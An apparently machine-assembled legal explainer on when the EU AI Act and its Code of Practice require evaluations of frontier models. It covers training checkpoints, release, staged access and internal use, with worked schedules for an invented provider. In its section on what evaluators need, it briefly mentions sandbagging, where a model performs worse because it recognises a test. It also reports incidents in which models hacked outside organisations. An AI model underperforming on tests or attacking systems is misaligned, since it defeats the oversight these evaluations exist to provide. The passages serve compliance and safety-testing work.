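### Models that gain the status after release

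Suppose the invented provider releases a small model trained with 5×10²⁴ FLOP, and a year later it has a very large number of users. The Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk under Article 52(4), using criteria that include the number of users. The duties under Article 55 begin when the provider learns of the decision, so Article 55 could not have required an evaluation before release. The provider must then evaluate the model, and must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider the designation.

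However, if the provider should have notified the European Commission but did not, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1), and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if that was before release. Any evaluation the provider skipped in the meantime counts as missing, and the provider may also be fined for failing to notify.

A provider can also push a released model over the threshold by training it further. No evaluation was due before the original release, but the model acquires systemic-risk status as soon as its total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, normally while the new version is still in training. The provider is therefore already under a continuous duty to evaluate the model when it decides whether to release that version. The Commission may also change the thresholds or add benchmarks by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation,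 which can bring in models that their providers have not changed.

### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

A duty to evaluate a model during training can exist only if the Act applies before the model's release, and two provisions suggest that it does not. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model from the whole Act until the model is placed on the market or put into service.

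*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets these provisions to mean that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, the hypothetical provider's model is not a general-purpose AI model until 1 September 2026. It therefore cannot be one with systemic risk before then, and Article 55 does not apply to any of its training.

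The European Commission took the opposite view in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the final Code. It accepted Article 2(8) "as a general matter" but held that some duties concern the development phase of models intended for the market. Its examples were the duties to notify, to document training and testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risk. For the last of these, it relied on Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks from a model's "development". It quoted the definition in Article 3(63) but stopped just before the exclusion, which it did not address. The July 2025 guidelines quote the exclusion in full, but neither the section on the definition nor the one on the lifecycle explains how the exclusion fits with duties during development.

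Article 52(1) is good evidence for the Commission's view. It requires providers to notify the Commission once they know that a model *will* meet the threshold, which makes most sense if they are still planning or training the model. Recital 112 explains that providers can know this before training ends. A sceptic can reply that Article 52(1) applies only to notification, and that the legislature may have wanted the Commission to learn of large models early without regulating how companies train them.

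"Development" in Article 55(1)(b) most naturally means the work before a model's release, because the article lists development, placing on the market and use in the order in which they normally happen. The sceptic could still read it as work on a model after release, such as the December update. But under Recital 114, providers are also expected to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. On the strict reading, nobody has a duty to carry out those evaluations, because no model counts as a general-purpose AI model until that moment.

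The wording of the exclusion gives less support to either side. It covers models "used for" development, and a model being trained for sale is arguably being developed rather than used for development. But the exclusion also refers to the time "before they are placed on the market", so the legislature evidently had future products in mind as well as laboratory experiments.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, takes a position between the two. In this unreviewed preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, he reads Article 2(8) as arguably excluding research, testing and development before any deployment, internal or external. A summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* lists experimentation and planning as examples of activities that do not trigger the Act in themselves. But Pistillo treats providers' duties before public release, for models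 that the Act does cover, as a separate question, and gives Article 55 as an example of such a duty. He also quotes Van Eecke and Regenhardt (2024), who wrote that it is "difficult to assess" when research, testing and development come within the Act.

The provisions can be reconciled if the duties become enforceable on release but also cover work the provider should have done earlier. Under this reading, a company that never releases its model has no duties under Article 55, but one that does has to show that it assessed the risks during training. The invented provider would act almost the same way as under the Commission's reading, because it plans to release its model in September and will need records of that assessment by then.

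The two readings differ mainly in when the Commission can act. If the duties become enforceable only on release, the Commission cannot penalise a provider for skipping tests while the model is still in training. Under the Commission's reading, it can, at least if the model is intended for the market. That reading is more persuasive for a provider with a planned EU release, because it gives effect to Articles 52(1) and 55(1)(b) and to recital 114. It is weaker for a company that has not decided whether to release its model. The Commission's questions and answers cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and the Commission can argue that few companies spend that much without planning a product. But a company might still build a model for its own use, which raises separate questions about internal deployment.

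### The Framework deadlines

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more definite about timing for its signatories. It requires each signatory to adopt a Framework, a document setting out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory must describe and justify the points in the lifecycle at which it will run evaluations. It must also define what level of risk it will accept, usually using risk tiers, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

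The signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. If the invented provider notifies on 16 February 2026, the first deadline is 16 March, two weeks after the run starts, and the second is 18 August. It must meet both, so it has to confirm the Framework by 16 March. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming, so if it confirms on 16 March, the copy is due by 23 March.

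The four weeks run from the actual notification. A provider that notifies on 3 February, the day after fixing its plan, must confirm its Framework by 3 March, while one that waits until the last permitted day to notify has a deadline almost two weeks later. This small disadvantage for early notifiers is probably unintended. It matters mostly to companies training their first model of this size, because a company with such a model already on the market should have a Framework to update.

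Measure 1.1 sets no separate deadline for a model that gains systemic-risk status after release. The deadline of two weeks before release has already passed, and if the Commission designates the model under Article 52(4), there may have been no notification to start the four-week period. Since Article 55 applies as soon as the provider learns of the designation, the safest course is to adopt a Framework and begin the full assessment immediately.

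### Trigger points and lighter-touch evaluations

Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. For testing, this means running lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". A provider may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer), or affordances such as internet access. A lighter-touch evaluation might be an automated set of questions that takes an afternoon. It need not meet the quality standards in Appendix 3 of the Code, so a provider can run one often without assembling a team of specialists each time.

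Samwald and colleagues set no minimum number of trigger points and no maximum gap between them, so a provider could name a single trigger at the end of pre-training and claim to have followed the measure. That plan would be hard to defend, because the provider has to justify its triggers in a document that the AI Office receives, and the Code's recitals call for interpreting its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the AI Office would have to argue that the plan was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that the provider missed a deadline.

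Results from lighter-touch evaluations, serious incidents and monitoring after release may lead the provider to broaden or deepen its assessment, or to carry out a full one. During a first training run there are no users to monitor, so the evidence comes mainly from the provider's own tests and from incidents involving the model. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The provider must carry out a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market and when certain conditions in Measure 7.6 arise, but it need not repeat earlier work that is still valid.

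The Code does not specify what test result should lead to a full assessment. The risk tiers in the Framework are an obvious basis for a rule, because they are meant to help decide what level of risk is acceptable. A provider could escalate when

s + g + m ≥ T,

where s is the score at the current trigger, g is the gain it expects before the next one, m is a margin for abilities that a quick test may miss, and T is the score that corresponds to the next tier. Suppose the invented provider sets T at 60% on a set of cyberattack tasks. The model scores 30% at one trigger and 38% at the next, so the provider expects a further 8 points by the one after. With a margin of 15 points, the sum is 61%, and the provider escalates although the model itself is far below the tier. Without the margin and the forecast, it might not find out until the model had crossed.

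Escalation can also halt training. Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, allows signatories to proceed with development only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. After a poor result in May, the provider may therefore have to add safeguards before it trains the model further, not just before the September release.

### What the earlier drafts fixed

Earlier drafts were more specific. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would have had to prepare their Framework before starting the final training run and have evaluators ready to begin. The invented provider would have needed its Framework by 2 March instead of 16 March. During training, signatories would have assessed risk at milestones set in advance, "for example" at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency).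 The drafters suggested spacing the milestones further apart early in training and closer together towards the end.

That draft also set one firm interval, but only for deployed models, which Signatories had to reassess at least every six months. A proposed performance indicator would have required them to re-run all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and half of those relevant to lower tiers, every six months.

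The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the fixed six-month cycle to avoid unnecessary work. It moved the Framework deadline to four weeks after notification and kept the two- to four-fold spacing as one example of when to test. A signatory could instead test after a phase of reinforcement learning, before giving more people access, or when the model reached a set level of training loss, a measure of its prediction errors. But it had to define and document its milestones before training started. At each milestone, it had to assess whether the model might reach a risk tier that lacked adequate safeguards before the next milestone, and have those safeguards ready in time.

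The drafts never fixed an interval for evaluation during training. They gave compute figures only as examples, and the final Measure 1.2 omits them. More importantly, the final text drops the rule that signatories define their milestones before training. The hypothetical provider can therefore train for two weeks before it has to confirm its Framework, the document that describes its trigger points. If it uses compute at a steady rate, it will have used about 5.5×10²⁴ FLOP by then, just over half the threshold for systemic risk. A company that trained faster could pass the threshold before it had to confirm its Framework.

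### A schedule for the invented provider

The schedule below is one way for the invented provider to apply Measure 1.2. It assumes that pre-training uses 5×10²⁵ FLOP, that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use the remaining 10²⁵, and that compute is used at a constant rate throughout. The provider should settle the schedule before 2 March, because the first test comes eight days before its Framework is due.

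| Trigger | Expected date in 2026 | What the provider runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 8 March | Automated questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, mainly to check that the tests work |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 March | The same questions, with a first comparison against the forecast made before training |
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP | 22 April | The same questions, plus short coding and security tasks |
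| 3×10²⁵ FLOP | 17 May | As in April, with a decision on whether to escalate |
| 4×10²⁵ FLOP | 11 June | As in May, plus longer tasks in which the model uses tools |
| End of pre-training, 5×10²⁵ FLOP | 7 July | All of the above |
| Midway through post-training | 19 July | Tool-using tasks and tests for deceptive behaviour |
| End of training, 6×10²⁵ FLOP | 1 August | Full assessment, to finish before release |
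| Wider staff access, new tools or a network connection | Before each change | Tests of the risks that the change affects |

After the first test, the compute triggers are 10²⁵ FLOP apart, or about 25 days at a constant rate of training. Equal steps make the tests more frequent relative to the compute already used as training continues, as the second draft suggested. Testing only at each doubling would require fewer tests, but it would leave about seven weeks between 2×10²⁵ and 4×10²⁵ FLOP. If hardware failures delay the run, the compute-triggered tests are delayed too, whereas tests on fixed dates would come too early, when the model had changed less than the provider expected.

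The triggers for access and tools have no dates because they don't depend on how much the model has learned. Even if its weights don't change, a model poses a greater risk when it can reach the internet than when it only answers questions on an isolated server. A schedule based on compute alone wouldn't account for that added risk.

### What a checkpoint can reveal

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Testing one gives direct evidence about the model as it stands. If the June checkpoint can already help a novice with a dangerous procedure, the provider doesn't need a forecast to justify tightening security straight away, since a thief could steal those weights long before September.

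Predicting the finished model's abilities from a checkpoint is harder. Average measures of performance, such as training loss, tend to improve fairly smoothly during training, so a provider can extend the trend and notice if the model departs from it. Success on a particular dangerous task may not improve as smoothly. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰, which is about 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9, and 60% when p is 0.95. If an evaluator records only whether the model finishes the task, its ability appears to jump late in training. Scoring each step shows the steady improvement and gives the evaluator an earlier warning.

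A model can also score low because of the test's format. During pre-training it learns to continue text, and it may answer a question with more questions because many web pages contain lists of them. The provider can reduce this problem by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. This takes little compute compared with the main run, but it only approximates the months of work that the company may later put into the model.

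Pre-training checkpoints are a particularly weak guide to what the model learns later. In the invented plan, a sixth of the compute comes after pre-training, and much of the model's skill with tools may develop in that phase. Its tendency to refuse dangerous requests or deceive its users also depends heavily on post-training. A reassuring result on 7 July is therefore poor evidence about the model the provider will release, but an alarming one is good reason to start the full assessment early. The provider should also keep the checkpoints it has tested. If it finds a dangerous ability in August, it can run the same test on the older copies to see when the ability appeared and whether the triggers for testing were too far apart.

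## Evaluation before a model is placed on the market

A provider must evaluate the finished model before first placing it on the market, even if testing a partly trained checkpoint has already given it some warning. The provider needs to know which event counts as the first placing on the market, because even a small preview can bring the deadline forward by weeks.

### What counts as placing on the market

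A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially in the EU, even for free. The European Commission's examples include supplying a model through programming interfaces, software libraries, downloads, cloud services, web chatbots, mobile apps or physical copies, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. The last example involves only one customer, and the definition sets no minimum number of users. The list also includes some internal uses, which are more contested.

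If the provider supplies the model to another company in the EU to build into a product, the model is placed on the market when that company gets access, even if the product takes a year to finish.

### Staged releases

Suppose the hypothetical provider gives five EU banks free trial access on 20 July 2026. It hopes to win them as customers, so the supply is probably commercial, which would place the model on the market six weeks before its public launch. The provider would then have to finish a full assessment before 20 July, while still training the model. Lending the model to an outside laboratory purely for safety testing probably would not place it on the market, because that is hard to describe as supplying it for use on the market.

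Opening the model to everyone on 1 September does not place it on the market a second time. Samwald and colleagues list staged access among their examples of safety mitigations. A provider might begin with vetted users and admit more as it learns how they use the model. But it cannot postpone the full assessment until the last stage, and an assessment based on use by five banks would not justify opening the model to millions of anonymous users.

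A launch outside the EU does not in itself place the model on the EU market. Suppose the developer opens the model to American customers on 3 August, and one of them sells an app built on it in the EU from 17 August. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market from 17 August, and the original developer is its provider. The developer can avoid being the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, for example in its licence. In that case the company selling the app becomes the provider and has to evaluate the model, even though it may not have access to the weights.

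Signatories gain less time from launching abroad first. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with the development or "use" of a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to cover the signatory and anyone else, without limiting it to the EU. A signatory that opened its model to American customers in August would already need an analysis supporting that judgement.

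The question arose in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its ability to find security flaws. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic named 12 American technology companies and gave access to another 40 unnamed organisations. If any of the 40 received the model in the EU for commercial use, Anthropic had probably placed it on the market there. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier instead relied on the Code, telling reporters that it obliges signatories to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

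### The full assessment, step by step

The full assessment has four steps, and most of the model evaluation takes place in the second.

The provider first identifies the systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues specify four that every signatory must consider: helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The provider must also look for other risks, such as threats to infrastructure or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

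The provider then analyses each risk, starting with information that does not depend on the model, such as incident data and expert interviews. It uses this information to design the evaluations, which may include sets of questions, practical tasks, red-teaming, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test rarely reveals a danger that its designers did not think of. The provider combines the results with its other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. A test score alone is not enough for that estimate. If a model completes 52% of a set of cyberattack tasks, the provider still has to work out who would misuse it and how well their targets could defend themselves.

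In the third step, the provider uses the criteria in its Framework to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimated the model's capabilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that users may get around. In the earlier example, the invented provider set the next risk tier at 60% on its cyberattack tasks and used a margin of 15 points. If the finished model scores 52%, adding the margin gives 67%, so the provider treats the tier as reached and needs the safeguards it planned for that tier.

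If the risks are not acceptable, the provider must not release the model until it has added safeguards, reassessed the risks and found them acceptable. It does not have to repeat every test. For example, a new filter on the model's answers would not change the score of 52%, which measures what the model can do without safeguards, but the provider has to test whether the filter works.

### Which versions to test

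The assessment covers every version that contributes to the risk, so testing only the safest one is not enough. Samwald and colleagues mention the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

Even if the provider never intends to release a version without safeguards, testing it shows what a user might get from the model by circumventing the safeguards, or what a thief could do with stolen weights. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. If the provider tested only the public version, a low score on biology questions could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it declined to answer. The Model Report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability.

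CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in 2026, as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If the two are versions of one model, assessing only Fable 5 would leave out Mythos, which gives selected organisations access to more dangerous capabilities.

### When earlier results can be reused

A signatory can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Most results from the spring and early summer will not qualify, because they come from lighter-touch evaluations and the model has changed since then.

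The Code also relaxes some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider compares its new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies does not need external evaluation for that risk, but the provider must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks.

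A reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. But Samwald and colleagues also accept models released before the Code was published in July 2025, if the provider knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. This is a weak point, because a provider can skip external evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that was never externally evaluated. Such comparisons are less useful for frontier models, which usually outperform their predecessors. For example, the invented provider's model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyber offence, because it scores higher than the reference model on cyberattack tasks.

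### What evaluators need

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations in a full assessment to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. To meet this standard, evaluators need time, skilled staff and much more access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

The time requirement has the greatest effect on a release schedule. Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a provider could allow less for a simple automated test. Five days would be harder to defend for a study in which novices attempt laboratory tasks. The Model Report must describe the resources that evaluators received, which may help the AI Office spot a rushed evaluation.

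Evaluators also have to draw out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They may vary the instructions, supply tools, give the model more computation for each answer or fine-tune it. They must put in at least as much effort as the people who would misuse the model in the provider's scenarios, and their set-up must match how the provider expects customers to use the model. If the invented provider plans to publish its weights, for instance, evaluators should try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. They also need methods to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse because it recognises a test.

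Depending on the test, adequate access can include the model's internal activations, its raw output probabilities, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Sharing these with more people makes theft or leaks more likely, so the provider has to secure the evaluations too. It must also supply enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can tell a software fault from a real limit of the model, so that a broken test is not mistaken for evidence of safety.

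### Independent external evaluators

For each systemic risk, a signatory must involve independent external evaluators as well as its own teams. Specialists in computer security would therefore not normally cover biological risks as well. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. A fee for one evaluation probably does not compromise that independence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have difficulty claiming to be independent of it.

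The Code allows two exceptions, one for similarly safe or safer models and one for a provider that looks early but cannot find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. That provider may proceed without them, but it has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the absence in its Model Report.

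The second exception could apply fairly often at first, because there are few qualified evaluators. The European Commission plans to take into account that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may initially be inconsistent. However, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, quotes Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as saying the AI Office had sent information requests on issues including external evaluation. The requests followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations, so they do not show that either company had skipped tests before a release.

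The evaluators do not have to be European or public bodies. The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester before deployment, but the final text does not require it to test a model before release. A provider can therefore meet the requirement without giving any EU authority access to the model. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had only held talks with the company. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

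### The Model Report and the 15-day delay

The provider presents the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report describes the model, its versions and the safeguards, gives the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and includes all relevant evaluation results and any available reports from external evaluators. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the scores represent.

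Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the Model Report as due before release. Measure 7.7 is slightly looser, requiring the provider to give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The provider can therefore deliver the report and release the model on the same day. The Code requires neither a waiting period nor the AI Office's approval, so officials might not start reading the report until the model is in use.

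Under the same measure, a provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be acceptable, and how the provider decided to proceed. It must also cover anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

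A provider that uses this allowance must still finish the full assessment in Measure 1.2 on time, because its deadline has no exception for a late report. The contents of the interim report support this reading, since a provider cannot justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable before it has finished analysing them. The material it may submit later is mainly the detailed evidence, including the test results and the external reports. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have a provider's reasons for releasing a model but not the data to check them.

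The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter does not define good faith or explain how a provider learns whether the AI Office thinks it has met the condition. A provider that expects to need the delay would be wise to ask the AI Office before release. It is also unclear how much of the report can remain unwritten at release. Under Commitment 7, signatories create the report before placing the model on the market, and Measure 7.7 allows them to delay "providing" it. On a strict reading, the full report must exist on release day even if the AI Office receives it later. But an interim report would then serve little purpose, so the drafters probably expected some providers to still be writing the full report at that point.

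### Counting back from 1 September

The invented provider finishes training on Saturday 1 August 2026 and plans to release the model on Tuesday 1 September. The schedule below uses the Code's example of 20 business days for both the search and the evaluation, and assumes another two weeks for choosing evaluators and agreeing terms. Business days are Monday to Friday, ignoring public holidays.

| Date in 2026 | What the provider does |
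|---|---|
| 22 June | Opens a public call for external evaluators |
| 17 July | Closes the call and begins choosing evaluators |
| 3 August | Gives internal and external evaluators the finished model |
| 28 August | Receives the results after 20 business days |
| 31 August | Decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| 1 September | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report |
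| 22 September | Delivers the full Model Report, if the AI Office has accepted the delay |

A provider with evaluators under contract therefore needs about four weeks between the end of training and release. A provider that still has to find them needs at least eight weeks from the opening of its call for evaluators, plus time to agree contracts, but it can search during training. A provider that allows much less time will have to explain why, although neither figure is a fixed legal minimum.

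The schedule leaves one working day between the end of testing and release, so it works only if the results are good. With a score of 52% and a margin of 15 points, the provider has to add safeguards and test them. If building them takes ten business days and evaluating them takes ten more, the earliest release date is 28 September. The provider cannot use the 15-day delay to keep the original date, because the unfinished work is part of the assessment.

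The provider could save time by preparing in July. Evaluators can write and debug their tests on a late checkpoint, and the provider can build the safeguards for the next tier before it knows whether it will need them. It can also test for different risks in parallel. But if evaluators start collecting results before training ends, some results will come from a different model from the one the provider releases.

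### When the tested model differs from the released one

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. For example, evaluators may receive a snapshot from July, while customers receive weights from August with different safeguards and tools. The Code does not require evaluators to test the exact weights that the provider will release. Its requirements are broader. Earlier results must still be appropriate and informative about real use, and the safety margin must allow for improvements after the assessment.

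How much the difference matters depends on what changed. Another round of training on computer code could make the model better at cyberattacks, so the earlier capability scores might be too low. Training the model to refuse fewer harmless requests might leave its abilities unchanged but make it easier to persuade to answer dangerous ones. New tools matter too, even if the weights stay the same. After each change, the provider has to identify which results could now be wrong and repeat those tests.

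A quick comparison of the two versions helps, but only if the test is large enough. Suppose the July snapshot solves 40% of 200 biology tasks and the release version solves 43%. If the provider treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks. Here it is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 13. The comparison cannot rule out a substantial increase. The provider would need roughly 2,200 tasks for a difference of 3 points to equal two standard errors, though giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the answers one by one can reduce that number.

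The snapshot does not formally qualify as a safe reference model under the Code, because it has not completed a full assessment and the AI Office has not received a Model Report on it. The provider therefore cannot avoid external evaluation of the release version by arguing that it is similarly safe to the snapshot. The Code's criteria are still a useful checklist for comparing the two.

The safest approach is to freeze the weights before the main evaluation begins on 3 August and change them afterwards only if the results require it. The provider can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights to show that evaluators and customers received the same ones. It can also note the safeguards, system instructions and tools used in each test. If it must change the weights in late August, it should repeat the affected tests before release, with the external evaluators if the change affects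 a risk they examined.

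## Evaluation before a company uses a model internally

Companies often use a model themselves for weeks or months before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic gave its staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training the model. In the May 2026 version of his paper on internal deployment, Pistillo takes these examples from the companies' own documents. He also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

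Internal models can be riskier than the versions customers receive. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that staff may use a helpful-only version, give it write access to experimental code, or let it launch training runs. Tests of the public chatbot reveal little about the risks of these internal uses.

Suppose the hypothetical provider gives 300 of its engineers, some of them in Dublin, a snapshot of its model on 22 July 2026, about six weeks before release. Whether it must complete a full assessment first depends mainly on whether this internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

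### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the processes it is used for are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU.

The example reverses an exemption in recital 97 of the Act. The recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission concludes that a model failing either condition is on the market. That does not strictly follow, because losing the exemption does not show that anybody supplied the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, as the Act's definition requires.

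The exemption may not cover models with systemic risk. The next sentence of the recital states that these models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission limited the exemption to models without systemic risk in its questions and answers of December 2024, but did not repeat that limit in the guidelines.

The limit matters because, under recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The guidelines do repeat this rule. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A coding assistant for the Dublin engineers is such a system, since it combines the model with an interface, tools and permissions. If the exemption is unavailable, it makes no difference whether the engineers' work is essential to a product.

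### Code, training data and research

Suppose the engineers use the July snapshot to write the software that runs the company's chatbot. In the guidelines, "essential" describes the process, not the model. The company could not offer a chatbot without writing and maintaining software, so this use probably meets the test even though the engineers could write the software by hand. The provider could object that almost everything a company does supports its products in some way, so this reading would leave little of the exemption. A sensible limit would exclude uses that the company could stop immediately without affecting its customers, such as summarising meetings. Using the model to rank job applicants in Dublin would count in any case, because it affects their rights.

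A model that generates training data for a released model is harder to classify. If the two share a large pre-training run, they are probably versions of one model, and the provider must assess both before release anyway. If the provider pre-trained them separately, generating the data is still part of training the released model, which is clearly essential to supplying it. But the guidelines refer to processes essential for "providing" a product, and there may be no product yet while the data is being generated. On a literal reading, the data-generating model might count as placed on the market only when the provider releases the other model, after the data has been generated. An evaluation due then would be too late to affect the internal use that made it necessary.

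The provider could also rely on the exclusion of models used for research and development before they reach the market, since it uses this model to develop another. Recital 110 weakens that argument because it lists models "training other models" among the sources of systemic risk. Legislators concerned about that risk probably did not mean to exclude every model that poses it.

A company that uses a model only for research could argue that the work is not essential to any product and affects nobody's rights, so the guidelines' example does not apply. It could also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads that exclusion narrowly, because a general model that a company merely assigns to its research team was not specifically developed for science, and because recital 25 treats research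 aimed at products differently from scientific research.

Pistillo distinguishes the two kinds of research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research by its small scale, controlled conditions and purpose. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, or one they build to study how networks compute, but not one that improves the company's training methods or makes its chips run more efficiently. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is very large in scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next commercial model. Even so, a company that uses its strongest model to automate its own AI research would struggle to call that work purely scientific.

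If the engineers' use of the model for coding places it on the market, the hypothetical provider has to finish its full assessment by 22 July instead of 1 September. Evaluators who needed 20 business days would have to start on 24 June, when the model is still in pre-training and the July snapshot does not yet exist. In practice, the provider would have to withhold the model from its engineers until the end of August. The Commission's list does not distinguish between an early snapshot and a finished model, and companies that rely on early internal use have good reason to contest the example.

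### The dispute over coverage

Opponents of coverage can cite Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but mentions general-purpose *models* only in connection with placing them on the market. The legislature had a term for internal use, "putting into service", and did not apply it to models. The ordinary meaning of "market" also supports this reading. Pistillo concedes that if a company could place a model on the market by handing it to its own staff, the Act would hardly need "putting into service" as a separate concept.

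One reply is that the Act's definition, which covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", is broader than ordinary usage. Pistillo notes that the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. However, that regulation concerns goods such as timber and coffee, and its definition explicitly includes such use, which the AI Act's does not.

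Pistillo finds the argument based on AI systems more persuasive. Model weights alone are of little use to a company's staff, so companies build their models into systems with tools and access to data. Once a company puts such a system into service for its own use, recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market. Apollo Research's summary of his work rejects the argument from Article 2(1)(a) for this reason. Pistillo adds that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it could perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

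The case for coverage is stronger than the case against it when staff in the EU use a model with systemic risk through an internal system. Opponents can answer that the Act may treat models and systems differently on purpose, and Pistillo himself cites Van Eecke and Regenhardt's view that the duties for general-purpose models are a "light" version of those for systems. The argument for coverage through systems also depends on a non-binding recital. But that recital concerns the words "placing on the market", which appear in Article 2(1)(a), and the Commission has adopted this interpretation in its guidelines.

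The case for applying Article 55 is much weaker if all the staff using the model are in California. Article 3(11) requires use "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that the meaning of that phrase is unsettled. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems run abroad if their output is used in the EU, for example if a company sends research results from an internal system in California to its Dublin office. But that provision mentions only AI systems, so it does not clearly make Article 55 apply to the model.

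### What the Code requires before internal use

Measure 4.2 of the Code covers a signatory's own use of a model as well as its release. The hypothetical provider must therefore judge the risks acceptable before its engineers start using the model on 22 July, even if the Act does not treat the model as on the market until September.

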